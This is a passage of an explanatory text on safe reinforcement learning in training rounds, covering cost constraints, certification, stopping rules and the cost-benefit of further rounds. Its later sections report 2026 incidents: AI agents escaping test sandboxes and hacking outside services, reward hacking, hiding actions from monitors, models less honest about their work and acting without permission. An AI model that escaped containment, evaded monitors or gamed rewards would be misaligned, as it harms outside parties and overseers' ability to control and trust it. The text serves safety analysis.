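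Certification takes many shifts, which is a reason to plan few rounds. At the 1,656 shifts per check calculated earlier, ten rounds take about 16,600 shifts. Five rounds need only about 1,440 shifts each, or 7,200 in total.

But some problems can't be solved in a few rounds, however large. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that depend on $d$ known features of each situation and action, with $H$ steps per episode and $N$ episodes per round. In the worst case, any learner needs on the order of

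$$\frac{H}{\log_d(NH)}$$

rounds, as long as $N$ doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The learner can't practise a late stage of the task until it knows how to get there. Within one round it can get past the known stages only by guessing, and the number of guesses it needs multiplies with every further step. With 10 features, 200 steps and 500 episodes per round, the formula gives 40 rounds, ignoring constants. Ten times as many episodes per round reduces that only to about 33.

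A learner that runs a single deterministic policy in each round needs far more rounds, on the order of $dH$ (2,000 in this example), because each such policy yields very little information. Running a mixture of exploratory policies within each round avoids most of this increase.

These bounds allow the effects of an action to differ at every step. If the effects are the same at every step, the smaller of $d$ and $H$ replaces $H$, again ignoring logarithms. The warehouse is easier still, because the robot already knows the outer route and an engineer can script part of the way through the bay. The operator can roughly estimate the number of rounds by counting the stages that the robot has to learn one after another. If it has to learn the entrance before it can practise the forklift lane, and the forklift lane before the exit, three rounds are a sensible minimum.

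Huang and colleagues also sketch a safe version, in which each round runs a cautious policy in some episodes and an exploratory one in the rest. Their constraint allows reward to fall only slightly from one round to the next, but the same arithmetic applies to cost. If only a share $\alpha$ of episodes is exploratory, the batch has to be $1/\alpha$ times as large to yield the same amount of exploratory data. A robot that may explore in one shift out of 21 needs 1,050 shifts to collect 50 exploratory ones.

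### Why an update can undo safety

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training it on data from the loading bay can change how the robot drives along the outer wall. The update may also send the robot to places where the old data provide little information about cost.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far a single update can move the policy. It maximises estimated reward under two conditions. The estimated cost must stay within $d$, and the average distance between the new and old policies, measured by a quantity called KL divergence, must be at most $\delta$. If the update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost satisfies

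$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over. The bound is measured from $d$ after every update, so the permitted overruns don't add up.

Each of them can be large, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ units, the permitted overrun is 14 units, more than the robot's entire limit. Reducing it to 1 unit would require a $\delta$ of about 0.00005, which would make learning very slow. Also, no one knows $\epsilon$ before the new policy has run.

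Because $\delta$ limits an average, the policy can also change a lot in one important place. Suppose the loading bay costs 30 units, the outer route costs 6, and the robot takes the bay in 13.5% of shifts. Its expected cost is about 9.2, which is safe. An update that makes it take the bay every time changes only one of its 200 decisions in a shift. The divergence at that junction is 2, so the average over the shift is 0.01 and the update meets the distance condition, even though the expected cost rises to 30.

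The cost condition is supposed to prevent this, but CPO calculates it from a linear approximation and a sample of episodes. A batch of 100 shifts would contain only 13 or 14 trips through the bay. If none of those trips happened to include a serious accident, the update could pass.

CPO also deals with only one task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that methods of this kind don't address what happens when somebody later adapts the policy to another task.

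### Wrong prices and wrong values after offline training

The primal-dual algorithms described earlier enforce the limit by putting a price on cost. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. The learner maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$ and adjusts the price after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size.

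In the warehouse where the bay route causes 30 units of damage, the outer route causes 24 fewer units and delivers 10 fewer bins. The robot takes the bay route if the price is below $10/24 \approx 0.42$ bins per unit of damage. With a step size of 0.001, a learner that starts with a price of zero raises it by 0.02 per update, so it would send the robot through the bay for the first 21 updates. A learner that starts with a price of 1,500 lowers it by 0.004 per update, so it would avoid the bay for about 375,000 updates.

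Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a gap that wide in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, where they trained policies offline and then continued training them online. On a simulated task called BallCircle, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online learning needed about 0.65.

The value estimates are wrong too. Offline methods raise the estimated cost of actions that the data don't contain, to keep the policy away from them. Most recorded actions have zero cost, so the estimated cost of familiar behaviour is close to zero. Online, the policy then stays with familiar behaviour even when its cost is far below the limit.

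Marvel, the method of Chen and colleagues, corrects both problems. Before going online, it re-estimates the offline policy's reward and cost from the same data, without the penalties for unfamiliar actions. It also adds a bonus where the policy is unsure what to do. Once online, it sets the multiplier from the current overrun, the accumulated overrun and any recent rise in cost, so the multiplier can respond within a few updates. These responses grow stronger when the cost is above the limit and weaker when it is below.

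Chen and colleagues tested the corrected values by measuring how closely the values' ranking of actions matched the ranking by actual results, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. In situations from the dataset, the correlation for cost rose from 0.17 to 0.83 on the BallCircle task and from −0.43 to 0.49 on CarRun. But in randomly chosen situations on CarRun it reached only 0.13, so the correction helps least in the unfamiliar situations that exploration is meant to reach.

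The table shows average reward and cost after 300 online episodes, with a cost limit of 20. Direct fine-tuning used the same multiplier rule as Marvel but kept the uncorrected values.

| Task | Offline policy (reward / cost) | Direct fine-tuning | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 580 / 19 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71 | 331 / 19 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64 | 538 / 17 |
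| CarRun, other offline method | 270 / 17 | 399 / 38 | 410 / 60 |

Direct fine-tuning made a safe policy much too conservative on BallCircle and made another unsafe on CarCircle. Marvel did far better in the first three rows, but in the last one it raised the cost of a policy that had been within the limit to three times the limit. The cost was back at 19 after another 1,200 episodes. Cost also rose sharply at the start of fine-tuning in some other runs. Marvel is therefore a way to reach a good candidate quickly, but an operator who needs every episode to be safe would have to run it in a simulator or behind a screen that can hand control back to the baseline.

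### Exploring between updates with COX-Q

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which constrains exploration as well as the policy being trained. Before acting, the learner slightly shifts the action its current policy would take. If the estimated cost is within the limit, it shifts the action towards a higher optimistic estimate of reward. If not, it looks for a direction that improves the estimates of both reward and cost.

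The size of the shift depends on how far the estimated cost is below the limit. If it is 4 units below and a full shift would add 8, the learner makes half the shift. If the estimated cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the learner doesn't shift at all. The learner also reduces the largest permitted shift while the cost of recent episodes is too high.

All this depends on the cost estimates, which training tends to push too low. COX-Q therefore trains several critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs. It pools their predictions and discards the lowest ones. It measures uncertainty by how much the critics disagree.

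On simulated walking robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the safety cost during data collection close to the allowed level, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Li and colleagues also tested it in a driving simulator. The table gives the number of collisions and off-road events during 512,000 steps of data collection, then collisions in 2,000 test drives with the trained policy. CAL is an earlier method that estimates safety cost cautiously, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the safety cost during data collection.

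| Scenario | CAL (collection / test) | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 / 186 | 3,215 / 97 | 1,665 / 99 |
| Intersection | 739 / 23 | 3,589 / 18 | 1,123 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 / 36 | 3,837 / 28 | 1,794 / 21 |

During collection, COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC. It had more than CAL in all three scenarios, but its trained policy collided about half as often as CAL's. ORAC's good result in overtaking is misleading, because its car failed to reach the goal in time in 887 of the 2,000 drives. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so small differences may be due to chance. More than a thousand unsafe events per scenario would also be unacceptable on a real road.

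On navigation tasks with rare costs, the exploration rule made little difference. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the learner exceeded the cost limit while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than the exploration rule, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

### Guarantees that survive an update

A certificate for the old policy doesn't apply to the new one unless something limits the difference between them. Limiting that difference is especially hard when people react to the robot. For example, forklift drivers may wait for a slow robot but cut in front of a fast one, so a safety distance based on records from the slow policy would be wrong for the fast one.

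*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a margin that will cover a new error with a chosen probability. In round $j$, the robot predicts a forklift's path and stays outside a radius $r_j$ around it. Afterwards, the operator calculates the radius $q_j$ that would have been enough for, say, 90% of the recorded paths, plus an allowance for sampling error. Using $q_j$ directly in the next round would be a mistake, because a smaller radius changes the robot's route and the drivers react to the new route.

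The next radius therefore includes an allowance for their reaction. Let $\kappa_r$ be the most that drivers' paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. If $q_j$ is smaller than $r_j$, the new radius is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa_r r_j}{1+\kappa_r}.$$

Suppose the robot kept 3 metres away when 1 metre would have been enough, and $\kappa_r = 0.5$. The new radius is $2.5/1.5 \approx 1.67$ metres, which is the measured 1 metre plus 0.67 metres for the drivers' reaction to the 1.33-metre change. If 1 metre is also enough in the next batch, the radius falls to about 1.22 metres.

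The operator can set the probability that each round's data support the chosen level of safety for the next policy. For 90% safety and 95% confidence in the data, a batch of fewer than 150 episodes can't certify any policy, because the allowance for sampling error uses up the whole 10% allowed for failure. The operator also has to know a safe radius for the first round and an upper limit for $\kappa_r$, which must be below 1. The proof that the radius settles requires a value below one third.

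In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with 1,000 episodes per round, the method reduced the radius to about 0.78 while keeping the guaranteed 90% coverage. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues left out the allowance for reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, the radius for a quadcopter flying among five others fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 metre by the fifth. But even without the allowance there were no collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions. That simulation also used a $\kappa_r$ of 0.6, which is too high for the convergence proof to apply.

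SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' method, instead limits the parameters of the new policy. Engineers first label the actions that are unsafe in each situation. The algorithm then calculates a range around each of the old policy's parameters. If all of a policy's parameters are within these ranges, its preferred action is safe in every labeled situation. After each training step, the algorithm moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest limit. For example, if a parameter started at 0.80 and may change by 0.05, an update to 0.90 becomes 0.85.

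Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy to avoid holes in the ice on a small grid, then adapted it to a grid with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, the policy solved the new grid, but only 10% of its episodes on the old grid were safe. A method that only discourages changes to important parameters kept 60% of them safe. SafeAdapt kept all of them safe and also solved the new grid, though it did slightly worse on the new task when the grid was larger.

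The certificate covers only the old task, a finite number of situations, and a policy that always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't cover random exploration. Labeling is also a problem. The warehouse's engineers can label a turn into a marked walkway as unsafe, but nobody knows yet whether the loading bay is unsafe. If they label the bay unsafe as a precaution, no later update can use it.

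The data used to enlarge a safe set can't normally also be used to certify it. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states that the robot can stay inside for $N$ steps with high probability. Their basic guarantee applies to a set the operator fixed in advance. If an algorithm uses the same data to search for a larger set and keeps updating it, the result is only a candidate until there is a separate argument for its safety. As with the lowest of the 20 estimates, the search tends to include states where the data happened to look good.

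The proof also uses an independent dataset for each of the $N$ steps, so a full shift would need 200 datasets. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that these come from separate collection runs, because slices of one log may depend on each other. An operator can at least use one dataset to decide where the new boundary in the loading bay should go, and a separate one, which the robot collects afterwards, to test that boundary. If the test fails and the boundary has to move, the next test needs new data.

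### Fewer failures to learn from

As the policy gets safer, its data contain fewer examples of what it should avoid. If one episode in 100 ends in failure, collecting 299 episodes gives a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If one in 1,000 does, it takes 2,995 episodes to get the same chance. If each of the robot's shifts is one episode, a batch of 500 shifts would contain about five failures at the higher rate. At the lower rate, there would be a 61% chance that the batch contained none.

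When recent batches contain few failures, a critic trained only on them may learn that nothing is dangerous. The next policy then takes more risks, failures return, and the critic learns about them again. The operator might mistake the rounds with few failures for proof that the danger has gone.

The simplest remedy is to keep every old failure in the training data, but this makes accidents look more common than they are. If the true rate is one in 1,000 shifts, a dataset of 500 shifts that includes five failures from an early batch makes accidents look ten times as common. A critic trained on this data will be too cautious unless the old failures get a lower weight, and the operator can't use the mixed data to certify anything. The old failures may also show mistakes that the new policy no longer makes and leave out the ones it does make.

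A simulator can produce any number of failures without damage, but only the kinds its engineers thought of. Deliberate testing on the real robot can find others. The operator could close the bay, put out empty boxes instead of pallets and start the robot in awkward positions. If one trial in ten fails under these conditions, 29 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. These trials show how the robot fails, but they don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary work.

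*Safe-support Q-learning* (2026), by contrast, learns from safe data alone. The warehouse robot would choose only among actions that appear in its safe records, so it would not need examples of crashes. Because it would never try anything new, the approach suits the policy that runs in ordinary shifts better than the one meant to enlarge the safe set.

### Three rounds with a language model

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of such rounds outside robotics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, and used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the expected cost within a limit.

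Safe RLHF ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model by today's standards. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke the latest model into harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, you would need to sample four answers at the original rate and 121 at the final rate. Without deliberate attacks, the later rounds would therefore have produced far fewer harmful answers to train on.

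In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues point out that the limit on average cost lets very cautious answers to some prompts make up for unsafe answers to others. They apply the limit to every prompt instead. The 2025 paper on high-confidence safety constraints, whose bounds certified the robot's baseline earlier, trains the model against a deliberately strict limit. It then accepts the model only if it passes a separate statistical safety test, a step that Safe RLHF lacked.

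## Deciding whether another round is worth its cost

Dai and colleagues trained their language model in three rounds. Training in rounds has no natural stopping point, so an operator has to compare the cost of the next round with what its data might improve.

### What to count

The final policy's average cost is the easiest figure to report, but it leaves out the costs incurred during training. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019, includes them in a measure called the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps.

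Very different kinds of harm can produce the same cost rate. For example, three rounds of 1,000 shifts, with 200 steps in each shift, could all average 8 units of cost per shift. In a steady round, every shift has a cost of 8 units. In a round with accidents, a single policy runs throughout, with a cost of 46 units in 50 shifts and 6 units in the other 950. In a round with a bad start, the first 100 shifts run a policy that always has a cost of 26 units per shift, and the remaining 900 run one that always has a cost of 6.

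| Measure | Steady | Accidents | Bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per step | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shifts with an expected cost above 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total overrun in expected cost | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Worst shift | 8 | 46 | 26 |
| Expected cost of the final policy | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Anyone who compared only the final policies would choose the bad start, the only round that broke the limit. The accidents appear only in the row for the worst shift. COX-Q likewise did well in its final driving tests, but those results don't include the many unsafe events during collection.

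An average also dilutes early damage as training goes on. If the robot follows the bad start with 10,000 baseline shifts, the cost rate falls from 0.04 to 0.031, barely above the baseline's 0.03, even though the first 100 shifts did 2,000 units more damage than the baseline would have done. Running more baseline shifts doesn't shrink the total extra cost over the baseline.

A robot can also lower its cost rate by standing still for half of every shift, so the operator should count the lost reward too. Regret measures that loss against the best safe policy, which nobody knows in advance. To decide whether to run another round, the operator should measure the loss against the baseline policy, because the robot would otherwise run that policy.

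### The break-even point

Suppose the next round takes 1,000 shifts. During the round, exploration reduces deliveries by an average of half a bin per shift and raises the mean cost from 6 units to 8. The operator estimates a 40% chance that the data will lead to a policy that delivers 0.3 more bins in every later shift, at the same mean cost as the baseline. Otherwise, the robot goes back to the baseline.

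The round loses 500 bins, and each later shift gains 0.12 bins on average. Counting reward alone, the round pays for itself after

$$\frac{1{,}000\cdot 0.5}{0.4\cdot 0.3} \approx 4{,}167$$

later shifts. This ignores the damage. If the operator would give up one bin to avoid one unit of damage, the 2 extra units per shift count as 2 more bins lost, and the figure becomes

$$\frac{1{,}000\cdot(0.5 + 1\cdot 2)}{0.4\cdot 0.3} \approx 20{,}833.$$

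Twenty robots working three shifts a day each would need 69 days to reach the lower figure and 347 days to reach the higher one. A single robot would need 19 years to reach the higher figure, so the same round can be worth running with a fleet but not with one robot.

Both figures average over success and failure. If the round succeeds, it recovers its full cost after 8,333 later shifts, but there is a 60% chance that it never recovers that cost.

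The break-even point is also very sensitive to the new policy's cost. If that policy costs 6.2 units per shift instead of 6, the extra damage cancels two thirds of the gain, and the break-even point rises to 62,500 shifts. At 6.3 units, the round never breaks even.

Finally, the warehouse has to stay the same for long enough to make the round worthwhile. Twenty robots work 21,900 shifts a year. If the operator rearranges the shelves every year, a round at the start of the year leaves 20,900 shifts to use the result, barely more than the break-even point.

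### Why the price applies only below the limit

Counting one unit of damage as equal to one bin is reasonable for scraped shelves, because ten scrapes are about ten times as bad as one. But this rate alone doesn't limit the harm. A company that expects ten million later shifts would put the round's expected benefit at 1.2 million bins, which would justify about 1,200 extra units of damage in each of the round's 1,000 shifts. A shift can do at most 50 units of damage, so the round would pass this test even if every shift ended in the worst possible accident.

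The operator should therefore discard any plan that could exceed the limit before working out whether the rest are worthwhile. The round above qualifies because its planned mean of 8 is below the limit of 10. A plan with a mean of 12 would not qualify, however useful its data might be. The operator must also be entitled to accept the harm in exchange for the benefit. A company can accept damage to its own shelves in return for more deliveries, but it can't trade away a worker's safety.

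### What an answer is worth

Data have value only if they might change a decision. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after seeing the data, minus the expected result of deciding now.

Suppose the operator has a candidate policy with a 40% chance of delivering 0.3 more bins per shift than the baseline and a 60% chance of delivering 0.4 fewer. Adopting it without testing would lose 0.12 bins per shift on average, so without data the operator keeps the baseline. A round that revealed whether the candidate was better would let the operator adopt it only in that case, so the information is worth an average of 0.12 bins for every later shift.

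Now suppose the candidate has a 90% chance of being better. Adopting it untested would gain 0.23 bins per shift on average, and knowing first whether it is better would raise this to 0.27. The information is worth 0.04 bins per shift, so the same round needs three times as many later shifts to be worthwhile. This comparison assumes the operator could adopt the candidate untested, but the safety limit rules that out unless the candidate's cost is already certified, so even a candidate that almost certainly delivers more bins may need a round to establish its cost.

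Real data leave some doubt, and reducing it takes more and more data, because halving a statistical error takes four times as much. Suppose that, for the candidate with a 40% chance of being better, 1,000 shifts give an estimate of its gain with a standard error of 0.2 bins. If the estimates are roughly normal and the operator adopts the candidate whenever the estimate is positive, the operator will reject about 7% of good candidates and adopt about 2% of bad ones. The information is then worth 0.107 bins per later shift, almost as much as knowing for certain whether the candidate is better.

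With 4,000 shifts, the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the operator would almost never choose wrongly, but the value would rise only to 0.120 bins. At the same rate per shift, loss and damage over the extra 3,000 shifts would total 7,500 bins. Making up for that would take about 560,000 later shifts, compared with about 23,500 for the first 1,000 shifts.

### Cheaper sources

A simulator can help the operator skip some rounds even if it is too crude to certify anything. Suppose it can identify half of the candidates that would fail, perhaps because the robot is too wide for the new route. In the original example, 60% of candidates fail, so the operator could skip the round 30% of the time and save 750 bins on average, counting damage at one bin per unit. The simulator is worth building if it costs less than that saving.

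If the simulator also rejects one good candidate in ten, and the robots have 30,000 later shifts, each wrong rejection gives up a gain of 9,000 bins but avoids losing 2,500 in another round, for a net loss of 6,500. This happens in 4% of cases, so wrong rejections lose 260 bins on average, which reduces the simulator's value to 490 bins.

Existing logs require no new data collection, and the operator can check their coverage without moving the robot. At Google's data centre, old logs produced a controller almost as good as the one produced by deliberate exploration. In a building where any exploration was risky, the logs might have been the better choice. The robot's logs would be useless for the loading bay, because the baseline never enters it.

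Demonstrations can fill part of that gap. A skilled driver could steer the robot through the bay 50 times, with the bay's staff watching, to show whether the route works and how long it takes. But these runs would not measure the average damage the policy causes. The recordings would also contain little about how to get out of awkward positions, because a good driver avoids the ones that the policy will sometimes get into.

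### Rules for a round in progress

The operator should write down the stopping rules before the round begins, because it is tempting to explain away bad results once the robot has collected half the data.

An operator who continues until the data prove that the round is over the limit may stop too late. Suppose the true mean cost is 12 units instead of the planned 8. With Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would again need 937 shifts, this time to prove that the mean is above the limit of 10, and by then the round would be almost over.

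A better rule stops the round on much weaker evidence. If the cost of a shift has a standard deviation of 10 units, the average of 100 shifts has a standard error of 1. The operator could pause whenever the last block of 100 shifts averages more than 10. A block triggers this rule about 98% of the time if the true mean is 12, and about 2% of the time if it is 8. With a true mean of 8, the chance of at least one false alarm in the ten blocks is roughly one in five. That is acceptable because a false alarm only means that someone looks at the records before the robot continues.

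For the robot, the rules might be:

- **Stop at once** if anyone is hurt or nearly hurt, if a kind of harm appears that the cost function leaves out, or if the mechanism for stopping the robot fails a test.
- **Pause and investigate** if a block of 100 shifts averages more than 10 units, or if damage after handovers to the baseline is higher than the critic predicted.
- **Shrink the round** if the baseline's own cost has risen, which leaves less slack, or if most new trips repeat what the data already show.
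- **Continue** if none of this applies and the remaining shifts are still worth their cost.

The last rule counts only future losses. Suppose the robot has completed 600 of the 1,000 shifts, and a successful result would apply to 20,000 later shifts. The remaining 400 shifts would lose 1,000 bins, including damage, and success would gain 6,000. The operator should continue only if those shifts have more than a one-in-six chance of leading to a better policy. The 1,500 bins already lost don't affect this threshold.

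### AI agents and harm outside the score

Most of these rules rely on a record of the harm. In 2026, developers of AI agents had problems because their records left out the harm that mattered most. These agents are language models that use tools to do things like run code or search the web. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of their ability to attack software, OpenAI's models broke out of the controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Such a test scores only whether a model solves the exercise, so the score doesn't reflect effects on other companies' servers.

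Ordinary use revealed gaps of the same kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access.

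### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as critical. It delayed its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to study how the models behaved.

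Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training runs with tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain level of capability. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing unless the alert is shown to be false is the right rule, but an agent may keep acting for an hour first. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so collecting data takes extra computing power that no cost rate would include.

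OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The test covers a kind of harm that was missing from the record, but it was added only after that harm had happened. Even 100 independent tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true attempt rate of 3%.

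In September, another research model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for two and a half more hours. Better detection alone would have done little to shorten that delay.

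OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An operator can do the same kind of deliberate testing in a closed loading bay. In OpenAI's case, it revealed problems that months of ordinary training had not.

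OpenAI has since trained its frontier models without live internet access. It also built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This control doesn't rely on each research project's own shutdown mechanism, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which cites a statement OpenAI published in November.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A count of incidents during training therefore includes only those that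 somebody noticed.

### Anthropic's flawed training environments

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in summer 2026 after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it traces part of the problem to the training tasks. Some were impossible to solve honestly, or gave a high reward for cheating (known as reward hacking).

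Anthropic had already reversed some training for this reason. In February, it discarded three days of a run after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed before it could be used again. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

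To see how much such flaws might matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed rewards can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the real incidents, because the experiment concentrated flaws that were scattered among many sound tasks in ordinary training. Anthropic presents the link as a hypothesis and doesn't consider cheating the only cause.

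By the end of August, most of the paused training was running again, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or a better monitor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Safe training takes up this staff time too, and no measure of damage per step includes it.

### Where the standard model stops fitting

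In a CMDP, the cost function exists before learning starts, and the learner observes the cost of every step. An algorithm such as OptPess-LP would not have helped with an agent that broke into another company's computers if the recorded cost of doing so was zero.

The robot's costs also have a known maximum, which allowed the operator to explore in one shift out of 11 when the baseline's true cost was 6. If a single bad shift could cost 50,000 units instead of 50, the same calculation would allow about one exploratory shift in 12,500. For an agent with internet access, nobody knows the maximum, so the calculation cannot give a safe share of exploration. Removing internet access directly limits the harm the agent can do, much as a speed governor does for the robot.

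Another difference is that penalizing measured harm can make harm harder to detect. A robot that loses reward for hitting shelves learns to hit fewer shelves, but an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons. In a CMDP, by contrast, the learner should use every recorded cost.

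Discarding three days of training restores an earlier version of a model, which is the closest these developers come to returning to a baseline. It doesn't undo anything the model has done to outside systems. It also doesn't certify how much harm the earlier version does, because there was no complete record of harm to calculate that from. OpenAI's test agents found ways to communicate between environments that were meant to be separate. If agents can do this during training, their episodes aren't independent, so the usual confidence bounds don't apply.

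### Safety cases before training continues

Developers can make a reasoned argument that a training run is safe even when they cannot demonstrate it with a single number. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a system, including its training.

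On 28 September 2026, a few days after the second pause began, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring complications that are hard to predict.

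The argument would have to cover how training discourages harmful behaviour, what contains the model if that fails, and how monitors would notice the failure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep records that nobody can alter and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company.

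OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training include stopping rules, according to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

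Letting any single reviewer veto is a cautious rule. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so their errors probably aren't independent. The dissenting report helps only if its writer has the time and access to find what the others overlooked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that full implementation would be a great improvement on current practice, but he didn't know whether it would be enough.

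His article also describes a round whose result OpenAI decided not to deploy. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI kept the older model in service and planned further training from the same base. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI states that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

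A company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while other people get much of the benefit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed common standards partly for this reason, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. Under their proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said this was unrelated to any safety incident.

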